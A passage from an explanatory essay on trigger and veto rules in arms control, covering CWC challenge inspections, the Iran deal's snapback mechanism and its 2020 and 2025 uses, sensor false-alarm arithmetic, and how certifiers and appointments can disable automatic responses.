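The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reverses the usual vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. The steps are:

1. The requesting country sends the request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council of the organisation in The Hague that runs the convention, and to its Director-General.
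2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
4. The inspected country hears of the request at least 12 hours before the team arrives. It must give access, but may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
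5. The Council reviews the report, and if it finds that the right was abused, it considers charging the accuser for the costs.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member Executive Council. If both the accuser and the accused have seats, only 39 members can vote, so the accused government would have to persuade 31 of them within half a day. The inspection goes ahead if nine don't vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not come into force, uses the opposite rule for a very similar inspection. Thirty of its council's 51 members would have to vote in favour, so 22 could prevent an inspection by abstaining.

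In the example of the five owners, a rule that an inspection goes ahead unless four vote to stop it is the same as a rule that it goes ahead if at least two vote yes, provided everybody votes. Warranted inspections would happen 99.3 per cent of the time and unwarranted ones 8.1 per cent. With real governments, reversing the default not only lowers the threshold but also counts members who are absent, undecided or afraid to offend anyone in favour of the inspection.

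An unwarranted inspection causes a few days of trouble, which is why governments could accept so low a threshold. Protection against abuse comes mostly from the review afterwards. But a voting rule cannot make governments request inspections, and no member is publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it knows, and can expect an inspection in return. If the team finds nothing, perhaps because the host used the days before full access to clean up, the accused government will seem to have been cleared. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately or use other procedures. The right to request an inspection may still discourage some cheating, but nobody has seen how it would work if a large country refused to let the inspectors leave the airport.

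### Sanctions that return by themselves

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments did not want to lift UN sanctions if Russia or China could later veto restoring them. The Security Council therefore included an automatic trigger, known as "snapback", in Resolution 2231.

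Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, any participating country could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance by another. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Russia and China had agreed in advance to give up their veto over the return of sanctions on Iran for ten years, which is roughly what Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to accept permanently and for all countries.

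The United States was the first to try to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. It argued that Security Council Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president said he was not in a position to take further action. The United States declared the sanctions restored that September, but almost no other government acted on the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

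Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit, and it had suspended cooperation with inspectors after the Israeli and American attacks in June. The three offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for inspections, which suggests the threat had some effect, but the Europeans did not think the agreement went far enough.

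On 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and nine countries voted against it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September. They again required Iran to stop enriching uranium, restricted arms sales and froze the assets of listed people and companies. Iran said that its new agreement with the IAEA no longer applied.

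Russia and China refused to recognise any of this. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the 2015 agreement and skipped its dispute procedure, so their notice was void. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they and Iran declared in a joint letter that it had ended and that no UN sanctions remained. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions. The committee that oversees UN sanctions for the Council works by consensus, which lets Russia and China obstruct it.

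The trigger worked as its drafters intended, since no veto stopped it. But it could not make two great powers enforce the sanctions, and one of them, China, was Iran's main oil customer. The sanctions' legal force still matters to governments, banks and shippers that follow the UN list, so the Europeans did better than they would have in an ordinary vote, which they would have lost to a veto.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is more convincing if the person making it has given up the power to back down. Snapback only partly met this condition, because a government still had to decide to start it. Britain, France and Germany would lose the power to trigger it after 18 October 2025, which gave them a strong reason to use it before then, even if more months of negotiation might have been worthwhile. Snapback also worked in only one direction, because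 lifting the restored sanctions takes an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto.

### Speed, false alarms and abuse

Acting quickly on little evidence leads to more mistakes, whether governments or machines decide. Suppose two sensors each miss 5 per cent of real attacks and each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If either sensor can trigger a response, the system catches 99.75 per cent of attacks and responds to a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. If both must agree, it catches 90.25 per cent and responds to a false alarm 0.01 per cent of the time. These figures again assume that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true of two radars of the same design. A missile defence needs its rule set in advance, because there are only minutes or seconds to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

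Abuse differs from error because the member that sets off the trigger may know that the alarm is false. In the example, an owner who always pushes for use raises the error rate sixfold under majority vote, and to 100 per cent if any single owner can set off the response. Owners have two main protections. They can let others stop the response, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or they can make the accuser pay later, which works only when money can repair the damage. Neither would help much against a wrongful launch.

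Much then depends on who certifies that the defined event has happened. Resolution 2231 left this to the accuser, who had only to *believe* that there was significant non-performance. This prevented long arguments about evidence, but the resolution named nobody to decide whether the accuser was entitled to complain. The American and European attempts to use the trigger, in 2020 and 2025, both turned into disputes about that entitlement, and each government decided for itself whether to recognise the result. The IAEA's fuel bank avoids this difficulty by giving the decision to the Director General, under criteria that the members approved beforehand. A technical official can judge whether a power station has lost its fuel supply, but would find it much harder to declare that a great power had broken a treaty.

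The certifier also has to be appointed, usually by an ordinary vote. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have automatically adopted rulings in trade disputes unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject the ruling. But appeal judges need every member's consent to take office, and the United States refused to approve new ones because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a case, so a country that loses in the first round can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

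If joint owners of a weapon or a defence made the response automatic but left appointments, budgets or sensor maintenance to unanimous consent, one member could disable the trigger years before it was needed, without ever voting against its use. The owners could reduce this danger by letting officials stay in office until members agree on successors, and by continuing the last budget if there is no new one. Ukraine's written right of consent failed in the 1990s because Ukraine lacked the equipment to enforce it, and an automatic trigger can also fail if nobody maintains its equipment.
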